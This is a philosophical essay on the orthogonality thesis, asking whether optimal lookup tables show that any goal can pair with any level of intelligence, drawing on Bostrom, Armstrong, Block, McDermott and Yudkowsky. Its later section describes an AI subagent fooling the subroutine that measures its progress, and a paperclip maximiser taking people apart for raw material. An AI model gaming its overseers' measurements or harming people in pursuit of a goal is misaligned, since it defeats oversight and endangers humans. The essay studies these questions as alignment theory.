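# Whose competence is in a lookup table? Optimal tables as evidence that intelligence and goals are independent

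## The argument from optimal tables, and the objection that someone had to fill them in

The orthogonality thesis, a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, is that an agent of more or less any intelligence could have more or less any final goal. A final goal is something the agent pursues for its own sake. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal axes are at right angles and a point can move along one without changing its position on the other. People who worry about advanced AI care about the thesis because, if it is true, nobody can infer from a machine's intelligence that it will be kind.

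One argument that intelligence and goals are independent uses lookup tables. A complete table would list every situation an agent could meet, with the best action for some goal beside each. An agent that followed the table would pursue that goal as well as anything could. Such a table seems to exist for every goal, so perfect competence seems possible for every goal. The objection is that the entries have to come from somewhere. If a clever planner worked them out, the cleverness may belong to the planner, and we still need to know whether such a planner is possible for every goal.

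### Weaker and stronger versions of the thesis

Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the thesis its standard form, in which an agent can in principle have "more or less any final goal", however intelligent or unintelligent it is, with few exceptions. His examples of goals for a machine include counting the grains of sand on Boracay and maximising the number of paperclips. By intelligence he means roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Bostrom borrows from Derek Parfit the case of a man who does not care at all about pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational in some richer sense, but he still counts as intelligent in Bostrom's sense if he plans superbly.

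Bostrom allows that a very unintelligent system might lack the memory for a very complicated goal, and that a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also allows that an agent may not really "have" a goal unless the goal is integrated with how the agent makes decisions. This last caveat makes it harder to say that a table has a goal, because a table contains actions and no statement of any goal.

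In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong goes further and calls the thesis false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence ("I want to be much less efficient!"), and he doubts that anything with such a goal would ever have grown intelligent. Other goals are too unwieldy for any agent to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or one that the agent needs twenty years to consult. He therefore defends a restricted version, which says that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence. He limits the claim to high intelligence because anyone can make an agent stupider. The claim is only about which agents can exist, and he does not try to show that an agent could move smoothly from one combination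 of goal and intelligence to another.

Both authors are making a claim about possibility. Bostrom notes that the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that advocates slide between this possibility claim, which is easy to defend, and the much more contentious claim that unfriendly AI is likely. An argument from tables could support only the possibility claim.

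Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* separates a weak form of the thesis from a more ambitious strong form. In the weak form, making paperclips is a tractable goal (one that a feasible amount of computation can work out how to achieve), so some possible agent pursues it. In the strong form, that agent also need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to its own nature, because "the agent is as tractable as the goal." Wanting a goal then adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it, though the goal itself can still be hopeless. Yudkowsky's example is making a certain cryptographic hash of the state of the universe come out as zero as often as possible, which nobody would know how to do for any reward.

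It is not quite settled how much extra difficulty would refute the strong form. In the comments on *Orthogonality Thesis* at Arbital, which hosted the same article earlier, Yudkowsky suggested counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be about 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, in which the efficiency gap shrinks towards zero as systems grow more sophisticated. Even if the maximiser needed to be only half as efficient, he thought 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high, though he would have called it "very likely".

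### What an optimal table is

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation an agent can be in. A lookup table stores a policy as a list of situations with an action beside each, so the agent only has to find the right row to act. Programmers use such tables to do work in advance. Yudkowsky's essay *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008) gives the example of a program that needs products of numbers between 1 and 100. The program can multiply each time, or it can compute all 10,000 products once and look them up afterward.

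Any agent's behaviour can, in principle, be described by a table of this sort. In the textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe an agent by the action it takes after every possible history of observations. For most agents, this table would be infinite unless we cap the length of the histories. Russell and Norvig add that the table describes the agent from outside, and that the program inside producing the same actions may be quite different. Conceptually, they explain, a rational agent is one whose table entries are all correct.

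Whether a table's entries are correct depends on the standard used to score them. Their example is a vacuum cleaner that sucks up dirt if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other of two squares. If it earns one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, and clean squares stay clean, no agent can expect to do better. But if it also loses one point for every move, the same table does badly, because the cleaner keeps moving between the squares after both are clean.

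An optimal table is a lookup table in which every entry is a best available action for a stated goal. We have to name the goal before looking at the table. An earlier forum version of Armstrong's paper, *General purpose intelligence*, points out that any agent making a finite number of decisions can be seen as maximising some utility function, that is, some numerical scoring of outcomes. If we could choose the goal afterwards, every table would be optimal for some goal, and calling a table optimal would not distinguish it from any other.

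### A workshop with three turns

A small example shows how someone might fill in an optimal table. A workshop starts with one machine and has three turns to make as many paperclips as possible. On each turn it can either *build*, which doubles the number of machines, or *make*, which produces one paperclip per machine and leaves the number of machines unchanged.

The method is backward induction, which finds the best action for the last turn and then works back to the first, using the answers already found. We write m for the number of machines.

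With one turn left, making yields m paperclips and building yields none, since no turn remains to use the new machines. The best total is m, so the entry is *make*.

With two turns left, building gives 2m machines for the last turn, which we know from the previous step are worth 2m paperclips. Making gives m paperclips now and leaves m machines for the last turn, worth another m, so the total is also 2m and either entry is correct.

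With three turns left, building gives 2m machines with two turns to go. The best total from two turns is twice the number of machines, so building yields 4m paperclips. Making yields m now and 2m later, or 3m in all. The entry is therefore *build*, and the best total is 4m. The workshop starts with one machine, so it can make at most four paperclips.

In symbols, let V(t, m) be the largest number of paperclips still obtainable with t turns left and m machines. Then V(0, m) = 0, and for every later step

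V(t, m) = the larger of V(t − 1, 2m) and m + V(t − 1, m).

The first term is the value of building and the second is the value of making. You can check the example by hand, because there are only eight ways to play three turns. Two of them, build-build-make and build-make-make, produce four paperclips, and these are the two sides of the tie. The greedy plan of making on every turn produces three, and building on every turn produces none.

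If the goal is instead to have the most machines at the end, paperclips score nothing and each machine left after the last turn scores one point. V(0, m) is now m, and the term for making no longer includes the added m. With one turn left, building gives 2m machines and making leaves m, so the entry is *build*. With two turns left, building leads to 4m and making to 2m, and with three left, building leads to 8m and making to 4m. Building is always strictly better, so one machine becomes eight over three turns.

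| Turns left | Machines | Best action for paperclips | Paperclips still to come | Best action for machines | Machines at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | build | 4 | build | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | either | 2 | build | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | either | 4 | build | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | make | 1 | build | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | make | 2 | build | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | make | 4 | build | 8 |

The procedure needed two kinds of information, a world model and a reward function. The world model describes the result of each action. Building doubles the number of machines, and making yields one paperclip per machine. The reward function states the goal as a score. Only the reward function changed between the two runs, while the world model and the instruction to work backwards and keep whichever option scores higher stayed the same.

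The two tables are also more alike than their goals. Both begin with *build*, and if we settle the ties in favour of building, they differ only in the last turn. Building machines is an instrumental goal for the paperclip table, worth pursuing early because it leads to more paperclips later, while for the other table it is the final goal. Somebody who watched only the first two turns might be unable to tell which goal the table served.

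### The argument and the objection in steps

The workshop makes the table argument look simple. Spelled out, it runs like this.

1. A final goal of the kind Armstrong allows gives a score to each way things could turn out.
2. If an agent can meet only finitely many situations, with finitely many actions in each, then in every situation some action does at least as well by that score as any other.
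3. So for every such goal there is an optimal table.
4. An agent that acts on the optimal table for a goal achieves that goal as well as any agent could in those situations.
5. How intelligent an agent is depends on how well it achieves its goals, whatever goes on inside it.
6. So for every such goal there can be an agent that pursues it with as much intelligence as those situations allow.

Steps 1 to 3 are mathematics, once we accept the restriction to finite cases. Step 5 has some support from Armstrong, who judges intelligence by whether an agent can effectively achieve its goals, regardless of whether its inner process fits a particular definition. But he also requires success in "varied and general situations". A perfect table for a three-turn workshop would fall far short of that, so the argument needs a table covering something more like a whole world.

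People also disagree about whether even a table of that size would count as intelligent. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* describes the general question of whether anything that behaves like an agent must have an agent's inner structure, usually including some kind of search. The objection to the table argument works whether or not the table counts as intelligent.

The objection grants that the tables exist and asks what they are evidence of.

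7. Of all the tables one could write down, very few are optimal for a given goal, so a table with every entry right needs an explanation.
8. The ordinary explanation is a constructor, meaning whatever determined the entries, and in the ordinary case the constructor worked out which actions were best for that goal.
9. In that case the competence is the constructor's. The table's good performance is borrowed competence: work that another system did earlier explains it.
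10. So the table shows that competence is available for the goal only if a constructor that can serve the goal is available.
11. Steps 1 to 3 establish that a table exists for every goal. They do not establish that a constructor does.

Hence the table alone does not show that competence is available for every goal.

Step 7 is easy to check in the workshop. Six situations with two actions each allow 64 tables. Four of them are optimal for paperclips (the two ties leave two free choices), and one is optimal for machines. The optimal share shrinks very quickly as the workshop gets more turns. With ten turns there are 55 situations, and only about one table in 70 trillion is optimal for paperclips, but the method for finding one is no longer than before.

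François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) gives the clearest statement of steps 8 and 9, though he has no particular interest in orthogonality. He considers an engineer who builds a chatbot by writing down an answer for each possible query. Nobody, he thinks, would call the chatbot intelligent. He makes the same point about an engineer who solves an IQ-test task and then writes the solution into a program: "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's". The program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper that carry the proof of a theorem. Chollet's general complaint is that people confuse a process with what it produces. The confusion is harmless with humans, because nobody is born knowing chess, and a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it. We cannot assume that a machine acquired its skill in the same way.

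Chollet also shows how easily a system can gain skill without such an ability. Given unlimited training data, he argues, a table that matches each new input to the nearest one it already holds can "solve" any video game, if it contains a dense sample of the possible situations with a suitable action for each. The table then plays well but is no better than before at handling situations outside the sampled region.

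The same thing happens if the workshop's rules change so that building triples the number of machines. After one build the workshop has three machines, and the table gives no action because it has no row for three machines. Backward induction, rerun with 3m in place of 2m, returns build, build, make, for nine paperclips. Russell and Norvig would say the table lacks autonomy, meaning that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own observations. The procedure has what the table lacks, which is a fair reason to place the competence in the procedure.

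The objection undermines one argument for the thesis but does not refute the thesis. A defender can also reply that a claim about which agents are possible does not depend on how they come to exist. Armstrong argues similarly about theoretical agents, setting aside whether they are practical or could be built and requiring only that a suitable algorithm exist. This reply gives some support to the weak form of the thesis but little to the strong form, which is a claim about difficulty. Acting from a table is trivially easy for every goal because all the hard work was done when the table was filled in. If some goals made that work harder than it should be, we could not tell from the finished tables.

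### Three questions to ask of any table

The objection runs together three questions that can have different answers.

In the workshop, most of the credit for the table's competence goes to backward induction, and some goes to whoever supplied the rules and the scores. It also matters whether the constructor shared the goal. Someone who wanted paperclips and an accountant working for a fee would fill in identical entries. One sceptic in the comments under Arbital's article objects that an argument about searching for good strategies concerns how hard it is to accomplish different goals, not how hard it is to *hold* them. The same objection applies to the accountant's table, which shows that someone can work out how to maximise paperclips but leaves open whether a good planner could want to.

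In one sense, the table doesn't need a constructor. Step 3 established that optimal tables exist whether or not anyone builds them, just as there is a correct list of the 10,000 products whether or not anyone has computed it. In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Yudkowsky considers a similar puzzle about consciousness rather than goals, involving a giant table that reproduces everything a human being would do. He insists on asking where such an improbable object came from, and in the ordinary case he traces its talk of consciousness back to the human brain whose responses it records. For goals, whether the constructor matters probably depends on what the table is for. An existence proof doesn't need one, but anyone who wants evidence about agents that could actually arise needs to know how this one did.

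A constructor is goal-neutral if it takes the goal as an input and works the same way whichever goal it is given, as backward induction does in the workshop. If the constructor is goal-neutral, the objection may help the thesis. Even if all the competence is the constructor's and none is the table's, the same competence can serve any of those goals. This is close to what Bostrom meant when he wrote that intelligent search for plans and policies can serve any goal. But if the constructor can fill in tables for only one goal, its success is little evidence about the others.

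Neutrality between goals can be partial, and it can require a larger table. If the workshop's goal is to make exactly three paperclips, the method still works and the first entry changes to *make*, but the table grows from six rows to seven because it now has to record how many paperclips already exist, which affects the score. That is a trivial addition, but some designs are restricted more seriously. Yudkowsky mentions the theoretical agent AIXI-tl, which can pursue only goals defined over its own sensory data. He does not count this against the thesis, which requires only that each goal have at least one suitable design.

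Christiano's deeper worry is that, at some level of organisation, a system's behaviour may have to reflect its goals, so that nobody could take generic behaviour at that level and point it at a new goal. Complex goals would then be at least slightly harder to pursue. This is one of several ways he thinks the strong form might fail, and he puts more weight on how little anyone understands the matter than on any particular example.

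*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a related point about living things. Classical decision theory assumes that what an agent knows is independent of what it values. The paper argues that the two can't be separated so neatly in evolved intelligence, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. It concludes that scenarios built on an absolute separation of intelligence and values are highly unrealistic. This probably fails as a reply to Bostrom, since a combination of intelligence and goals can be possible even if evolution would never produce it. But it is a fair comment on the workshop example, where the scores could change while everything else stayed the same because whoever set up the example put the rules and the scores on separate lines.

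## A table written by people: Block's conversation machine

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a table that people fill in using their own judgement, whereas a short procedure filled in every row of the workshop's table. His subject was intelligence rather than goals, and he wanted to show that a machine could behave just as an intelligent being would and still have no intelligence. He was arguing against a definition of intelligence suggested by the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Under that definition, anything able to reply sensibly to whatever the judge types is intelligent.

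### How the machine works

Block starts with every string of English sentences that a person could type in an hour. The list is extremely long but finite, because English has finitely many words. A large and clever team then keeps the "sensible" strings, meaning those that read as a conversation in which at least one party always makes a reasonable contribution. The team will probably need a definite character in mind, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha, imagined answering questions at a teletype.

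The machine stores the sensible strings on tape. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge answers with C. The machine then finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up. In a tidier variant, the programmers write one reply to each possible opening, then one reply to each thing the judge might type next, which produces a branching tree. In this table, each situation is the conversation so far, and its entry is the next thing to type.

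Block argues that the same method would work for more than typed conversation. He imagines Martians whose eyes, like film cameras, send the brain pictures made of black and white dots. Nobody would call them unintelligent for that, yet they could see only finitely many sequences of pictures in a given time. Programmers could in principle list every sequence and write a response to each, giving a robot every behavioural capacity that people have. This robot is usually called Blockhead, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*. The table argument needs something like Blockhead, because an agent has little opportunity to pursue a final goal in an hour of chat.

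### Who gets the credit

Block concludes that the machine is no brighter than a toaster, and that any intelligence it seems to show belongs to its programmers. He compares it to a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies if a sensible person is at the other end. Both relay somebody else's intelligence, but the person on the radio has to hear the question, while the programmers finish their work before the judge types anything. The machine therefore has a capacity to respond that the radio lacks, even though its programmers did the thinking behind the responses.

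Block also describes a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones moves second on one board and first on the other. He copies the first grandmaster's move onto the second board, waits for the reply, and plays that reply back on the first. The grandmasters are playing each other without knowing it. Jones found the method in a comic book, so his results are not evidence that he is clever.

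The chess story also illustrates a point about goals, though Block does not use it that way. Jones borrows skill that is already directed at winning, and he cannot redirect it. Whatever he wants, relaying moves earns him exactly one point from the two games, either a win and a loss or two draws. If he wanted to lose both, the method would be useless, because each grandmaster chooses moves in order to win.

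One might object that people program every machine, so by this reasoning no machine could have intelligence of its own. The philosopher Richard Purtill came close to accepting this in a 1971 article in the journal *Mind*. He argued that if the programmer wrote and stored the computer's answers in the Turing test, both sets of answers would come from people, and the judge would only be guessing which set had passed through a computer. As Saygin, Cicekli and Akman recount in *Turing Test* (2000), Purtill called the game a battle of wits between questioner and programmer, and he thought programs written by people could explain all computer output.

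Block does not go that far. He expects that if people ever build an intelligent machine, they will do it by giving the machine general ways to learn and solve problems. Its intelligence would then be its own, just as a child's is, however hard the parents worked on it. But somebody has already thought of each of the conversation machine's responses, so if it makes a clever pun, the programmers can name the colleague who came up with it.

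The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) agrees with him about this in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. A program can play a game far better than its programmer, and when it finds a forced win many moves deep, the programmer may never have known the win was there.

So the objection about borrowed competence applies to tables but not to everything people make. A machine with general means of learning and planning could be competent in its own right. Block leaves open whether such a machine would be just as competent with a different final goal, which is the question that matters for orthogonality.

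Block makes two claims about the machine that are easy to confuse. The first, in a footnote, concerns how the machine works inside. He explains that it is unintelligent because its processing is so elementary, and that it would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. The second, his remark about the programmers, concerns where the entries came from. The objection to the table argument depends only on this second claim.

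Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), rejects the claim about inner workings. He argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence, and that the example supports a version of behaviourism. Block's view conflicts with step 5, which judges intelligence by how well an agent achieves its goals, whatever goes on inside it. If Ben-Yami is right, step 5 may survive, but it becomes doubtful that a stored list could behave as well as an intelligent agent.

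A defender of step 5 can also reply that Block and Bostrom use "intelligence" differently. Block means the possession of thought or reason, while Bostrom means skill at finding means to ends, and a table might have the skill without the thought. But this reply doesn't answer the objection that somebody had to fill in the table, because the entries came from the programmers under either definition.

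### Recording the actors in advance

McDermott thinks philosophers have accepted the example too easily, without considering how big the table would be or how anyone could produce it. He lays down three ground rules:

1. The table must be exhaustive. A program that stored the judge's name and slotted it into later replies would be taking a shortcut.
2. Nobody may create the table by having people, or other sentient beings, act out all the possible conversations.
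3. It must remain an open possibility that someone will find a computational model of the human mind, at least if conscious experience is left aside.

He estimates the size of the exhaustive version by allowing the judge 500 characters per turn, made up mostly of words from a list of the 10,000 most common, with a few invented words and some punctuation. This gives about 3.3 × 10^367 possible messages per turn. For comparison, he puts the volume of the observable universe at about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is vastly smaller than an atomic nucleus.

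For a conversation of about 50 exchanges, he estimates a tree of roughly 10^17,500 nodes. The rounding is rather loose, since 10^367 raised to the 50th power is 10^18,350, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 10^22,278 as the figure in his 2014 version. A table of any of these sizes is too large for a human team to write. Block anticipated this objection and replied that his argument needs the machine to be only logically possible. He imagined electron-sized creatures who would do the recording if we agreed to wipe out their enemies.

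McDermott's case for the second rule begins with a single actor who sits at the keyboard and pretends to be Aunt Bertha, which anyone would call cheating. McDermott then replaces this actor with 10^367 tiny actors, each assigned one message that the judge might type. They all record their replies before the judge types, and the machine plays the one that fits. The actors repeat this for each new message, so the judge is still talking to actors, with a short delay.

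Next, the actors stay two messages ahead, which takes about 10^734 actors, and then three messages ahead, which takes about 10^1101. Eventually they record the whole tree before the judge arrives. McDermott sees no point at which the judge stops talking to the actors. If the early arrangements are cheating, so is the last one, and a longer gap between recording and playback makes no difference.

This kind of argument is risky because small changes can add up to a large one. By the end, the actors no longer need to hear anything from the judge, which is how Block distinguished his machine from a radio. But Block and McDermott agree about where the thinking happened. Each extra layer of recordings means the actors do their work earlier, but none of that work passes to the tape. Their conclusions differ, since Block offers the table as a counterexample to a definition and McDermott disqualifies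 it from the test.

### Turning an agent into a table

If actors may not write the entries, something else must, and McDermott proposes starting from a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind. The program runs in a loop in which it reads a message, reacts using a store of beliefs, and updates the store. Software called an optimising compiler can make such a program run faster without changing its behaviour. One common technique, loop unrolling, replaces a loop that performs an action once on each pass with longer code that performs it, for example, three times on each pass, so the computer spends less time checking whether to continue. McDermott takes this and related techniques to a ridiculous extreme.

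1. Add a time limit. Each pass through the loop carries an upper bound on the time remaining, which starts at one hour and shrinks every time, so the loop has to end.
2. Anticipate the message. In place of "read the message and react to it", write a separate branch for each of the 10^367 messages that the judge could send.
3. Work out the reaction. Within a branch, the message and the beliefs are both fixed, so the compiler can compute the reply and the updated beliefs in advance. It replaces all that reasoning with an instruction to print the reply. If the model would have needed a random number, the compiler draws one now.
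4. Unroll the loop. Copy the next pass into the end of every branch and repeat the process until each branch runs out of time.
5. Flatten the result. The branches inside branches become one long list of instructions of the form "if the first message was this and the second was that, print this".

That list has the same structure as Block's table. McDermott proves that steps like these can always turn the loop into such a list without changing its behaviour, provided the conversation has a fixed time limit. The steps remove the store of beliefs, so the model's belief that Aunt Bertha's husband is called Herb remains only as the reply "Herb" in an enormous number of rows.

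McDermott calls the steps mindless and concludes that the table can come into existence without a swarm of intelligent beings. That conclusion seems premature. In step 3 the compiler finds each reply by carrying out the model's operations on that message. If the model thinks when it runs, as he supposes it might, it would seem to think here too, once in every branch. The compiler would in effect be making Aunt Bertha rehearse every conversation she could have, which looks a lot like the crowd of actors. Perhaps simplifying a program's code is not the same as running it, but some process still has to work out the replies.

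Compiling an agent into a lookup table preserves whatever competence the agent had and adds none, as the workshop example shows. An agent whose goal is paperclips might run backward induction afresh on every turn. With three turns left and one machine, it builds, because building yields four paperclips and making yields three. A compiler can do that comparison beforehand and write *build* in the table. Doing the same for the other situations produces an optimal table for paperclips. If the compiler is instead given a greedy agent that makes paperclips on every turn, it writes *make* in every row, and the resulting table yields three paperclips instead of four.

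The compiler works the same way whatever the agent wants, but it is not a goal-neutral constructor, because its input is an agent that already has a goal and knows how to pursue it. Backward induction, by contrast, takes a goal as input and computes how to achieve it. If no agent can pursue a goal competently, the compiler has no agent to take as input for that goal.

### What the entries show about a goal

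Suppose somebody presents a table that gives a best action in every situation for one of Bostrom's odd goals, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay. What the table shows about that goal depends on whether people wrote the entries or a compiler extracted them from an agent.

If people wrote the table's entries, the table records what people can work out about counting sand. This is some evidence that competence can serve unusual goals, since people can plan for things they have never done, and Block's programmers have to imagine the concerns of somebody's aunt. But the evidence is about the writers, and anyone could have got it by asking them for a plan. It is also limited to human ability, so a table written by people cannot show that something much more intelligent than people could pursue the same goal.

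Whether the argument is circular depends on its conclusion. If the conclusion is that somebody could plan competently for sand counting, the argument is circular, because we assumed that when we supposed the writers got every entry right. The assumption is easy to see because the table is too large for any real team to write, so the writers are imaginary and have exactly the abilities we gave them.

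If the conclusion is that a competent agent could have sand counting as its *final goal*, the argument has a gap, because neither the writers nor the machine need have both the competence and the goal. The writers have the competence but, like the accountant who fills in the workshop's table for a fee, they may not share the goal. The machine acts to get the sand counted, but on Block's account it has no intelligence of its own.

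A compiled table closes this gap if the agent it came from really wanted to count sand and was good at it, because one agent then had both the competence and the goal. But that agent already shows that the two can go together, so the table adds no evidence. To extend the argument to every goal, we would have to assume a competent agent for every goal. That assumption is the orthogonality thesis, so the argument is circular here.

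Compiling can also make the goal harder to identify. McDermott sets aside Aunt Bertha's long-term goals, hopes and dreams because he is interested only in an hour of conversation. Two models with quite different goals for the next ten years might give the same replies for that hour. They would then compile to the same table, and nobody could recover the final goal from its entries.

McDermott reasons in roughly the other direction, from a table to an agent that it came from. He asks how anyone could dismiss the possibility that a table able to pass the Turing test is a heavily optimised version of a respectable model of a mind. That may be a good enough reply to Block, who is certain that the machine has no intelligence. It is much less useful to someone defending orthogonality, who needs a positive reason to think that a competent sand counter is possible.

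An actual table would be better evidence than an imagined one. If explorers found a long table with every entry right for counting sand, luck would be a poor explanation, and they could reasonably infer that something had worked out how to count sand well. That inference starts from an observation, so it isn't circular. It would still leave open whether that something cared about sand. But the table argument begins with tables that exist only mathematically, and when we imagine people or a compiler producing one, we make up its history ourselves.

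Denying that the table's competence has to be borrowed avoids both the circle and the gap. Michael Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that beliefs and desires are a matter of how a brain's outputs depend on its inputs, whatever mechanism connects them. On this view, Blockhead would have beliefs and desires of its own.

Pelczar uses a story about a demon to answer the complaint that Blockhead's responses were all written in advance. Before Pelczar was born, the demon wrote down in a notebook every way Pelczar's brain might respond at each stage of his life. The notebook would obviously not deprive Pelczar of a mind. He thinks he would still have one even if the demon used the notebook to move his brain from each state to the next.

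If Pelczar is right, an optimal table for counting sand could run an agent that wants to count sand, regardless of who wrote the entries. The argument for the weak form of the thesis would then no longer depend on the table's history. But it would depend mostly on his theory of desire, and people who doubt that a machine searching a tape can want anything have no more reason to believe it because the tape is very good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions one other way to resist Block, which is to deny that Blockhead is logically possible. This would not help the table argument, which needs such tables to be possible.

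Nor does Pelczar's view support the strong form, since it leaves open how hard the table was to fill in.

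## Planners who work for a goal that is not theirs

An accountant who fills in the workshop's table for a fee plans well for paperclips without caring about them. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis have argued from cases like this that if one mind can plan for a goal because it is paid to, another could plan just as well for the same goal because it wants to.

### Aliens who pay for paperclips

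In an Arbital article, Yudkowsky imagines aliens who credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. People would have no special intellectual difficulty with the job. They would estimate how many paperclips different policies would produce and look for one that produced many. They would also grow food, since starving people make few paperclips.

1. A capable mind with other goals can work out how to make a lot of paperclips if it has a reason to.
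2. What it works out are facts. The number of paperclips that would follow from a policy doesn't depend on why anyone asks.
3. So an agent could run the same calculation, and act on the answer, because it wants paperclips.
4. Nothing in the calculation is harder for this agent, so it can be at least as good at making paperclips as the paid mind.

Step 3 gives the weak form of the thesis and step 4 the strong form. For step 2, Yudkowsky draws on the philosopher David Hume, who noticed that writers on morals slide from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. On Yudkowsky's account, a paperclip maximiser needs to answer only questions about what is. If it takes a person apart for raw material, it does so because it thinks, and may well be right to think, that this leads to more paperclips, not because it disagrees with anyone about the value of human life.

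The workshop allows a small version of the aliens' offer. Suppose the manager wants only to have as many machines as possible at the end, and a client promises r extra machines, delivered after the last turn, for each paperclip. Building on every turn leaves eight machines and no paperclips. Building twice and then making leaves four machines and four paperclips, for a total of 4 + 4r machines. None of the other six ways of playing beats the better of these two. So if r is more than 1, a manager who cares nothing for paperclips makes four of them, which is as many as anyone could. If r is one half, the same manager makes none, despite knowing just as well how to make them. Yudkowsky's aliens avoid the problem of offering too little by being absurdly generous, at one point offering a galaxy's worth of resources per paperclip.

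Step 4 is the doubtful one, and Yudkowsky states what would make it false. Suppose an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake had to have a "defect of reflectivity", a blind spot that stopped it from realising how pointless paperclips are, and that this blind spot limited its intelligence. A superintelligence that made paperclips for pay would not need the blind spot and could be much more intelligent, so the strong form would be false.

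He also declines to make the thesis true by definition. An agent has to make sure that it keeps pursuing its goal, and that any successor it builds will too. If this were especially difficult for every goal except being nice to sapient life, he would count that against orthogonality. A paid planner avoids this difficulty because it only has to keep wanting the money.

An agent might also be worse at following a plan than at finding one. The forum essay *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* describes an AI that needs to see steady progress in paperclips. The AI might work out that studying quantum physics for a thousand years would yield the most paperclips, but be unable to put off making them for that long. The essay compares it to a drug addict who would get more drugs over a lifetime by becoming rich first, but can't wait.

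This objection seems to apply to only some designs. An agent that scores whole futures by how many paperclips they contain has no reason to be impatient. A comment under the essay suggests that orthogonality may fail for almost every architecture and still hold for at least one.

### Armstrong's employee and oracle

Armstrong tries to get from a planner who is paid to pursue a goal to an agent that has the goal itself, by moving the source of the incentive inside the agent. He starts with the case of someone holding a gun to your head, who can direct your efforts towards almost any goal without changing your intelligence. People already pursue a far wider range of instrumental goals than final ones, and his examples include walking dogs, bombing villages and putting sharks into tanks. He proposes turning such instrumental goals into an AI's final goals.

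1. Take a human-level AI that values its own survival above everything else.
2. Add a simple subroutine that measures progress towards some goal G, and punishes or erases the rest of the AI if there isn't enough.
3. The capable part now puts its full ability into G, as a means of surviving.
4. Count the two parts as one agent, whose goal is G.

In a gentler version, the subroutine is a corporation and the capable part is an employee whose wages come through an internal reward channel. Armstrong points out that real employees have organised the logistics of genocides for money.

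Whether step 4 works depends on what it takes to have a goal. Armstrong's informal test is whether a system reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, a system that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances has ice cream among its goals. The combined system passes this test. But its capable part wants to live, and the part that measures G is not very intelligent, so combining them doesn't obviously show that a capable *mind* could care about G.

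The arrangement also has a weakness that a simple G-seeking agent would lack, because the employee does as well by fooling the subroutine as by achieving G, and a clever employee will look for ways to fool it. Armstrong restricts the argument to goals that the "corporation" can measure, which helps only if the measurement is hard to fake. The employee is therefore poor support for the strong form, which says that no such handicap is necessary. Armstrong adds that an employee at all like a human would soon adopt the employer's goals, as some hostages come to side with their captors. That would produce one mind with both the ability and the goal, but it relies on a quirk of human psychology.

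For superhuman AI, Armstrong has a better argument, which uses an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what would happen if someone adopted a certain policy. A human-level agent with final goal G asks the oracle what each possible action would lead to, then picks the action that is best for G. Armstrong counts the pair as a superintelligent agent with goal G. Here the part that makes the decisions does have G as its final goal, and the oracle serves as a world model and need not have any goals. The agent could also produce a table by writing down its choice for every situation.

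But the agent has to know what to ask. In the three-turn workshop it could ask about all eight ways of playing. With a hundred turns there are about 10^30 ways, too many for any human-level agent to ask about each. An agent that knew backward induction would need only about 10,000 questions, one for each action in each of 5,050 situations. So some of the pair's competence depends on the agent. The agent could instead ask the oracle for the best plan, but then the oracle would be planning for G as well as predicting.

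Armstrong would reply that an oracle loses no ability by planning for a goal it does not hold. Any superintelligence has to design possible actions, predict their results and choose among them. Someone who denies orthogonality has to believe that an agent with one of the permitted goals can do all this but would lose the ability if its goal changed. It is hard to believe that prediction depends on the goal in this way, but easier to believe that the goal depends on intelligence. The asker who holds goal G in Armstrong's pair is only human-level, and a wiser asker might not have kept it.

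Another of Armstrong's tricks uses a moral AI that loves humans and would serve most goals for a day in return for a good enough reward afterwards. We turn it off in the evening without giving it the reward, and start a fresh copy the next morning. Armstrong argues that anyone who says this must fail is claiming that we could create an algorithm that does a day's work if we leave it on afterwards, but not one that does the same work if we then turn it off.

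Armstrong is right that turning the AI off in the evening can't change what it did at noon. But the AI works only while it expects the reward, so it has to be clever enough to serve G without seeing through the arrangement. He admits that such tricks may not work, and says that his results make the thesis more likely for agents we could build but don't prove it. He puts the burden on his opponents, who have to claim that no trick anyone could think of would ever work.

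### Why a finished table cannot settle the matter

None of these troubles can arise in a finished table, because an agent that acts from one never reviews the goal.

A complete lookup table for making paperclips would have a row for the situation in which a philosopher has just explained, correctly and clearly, why paperclips are not worth making. The entry in that row would be whatever action leads to the most paperclips, perhaps replying politely and going back to work. A mind that understood the explanation might stop, but the table cannot, because its constructor chose the action in every row by how many paperclips it would lead to.

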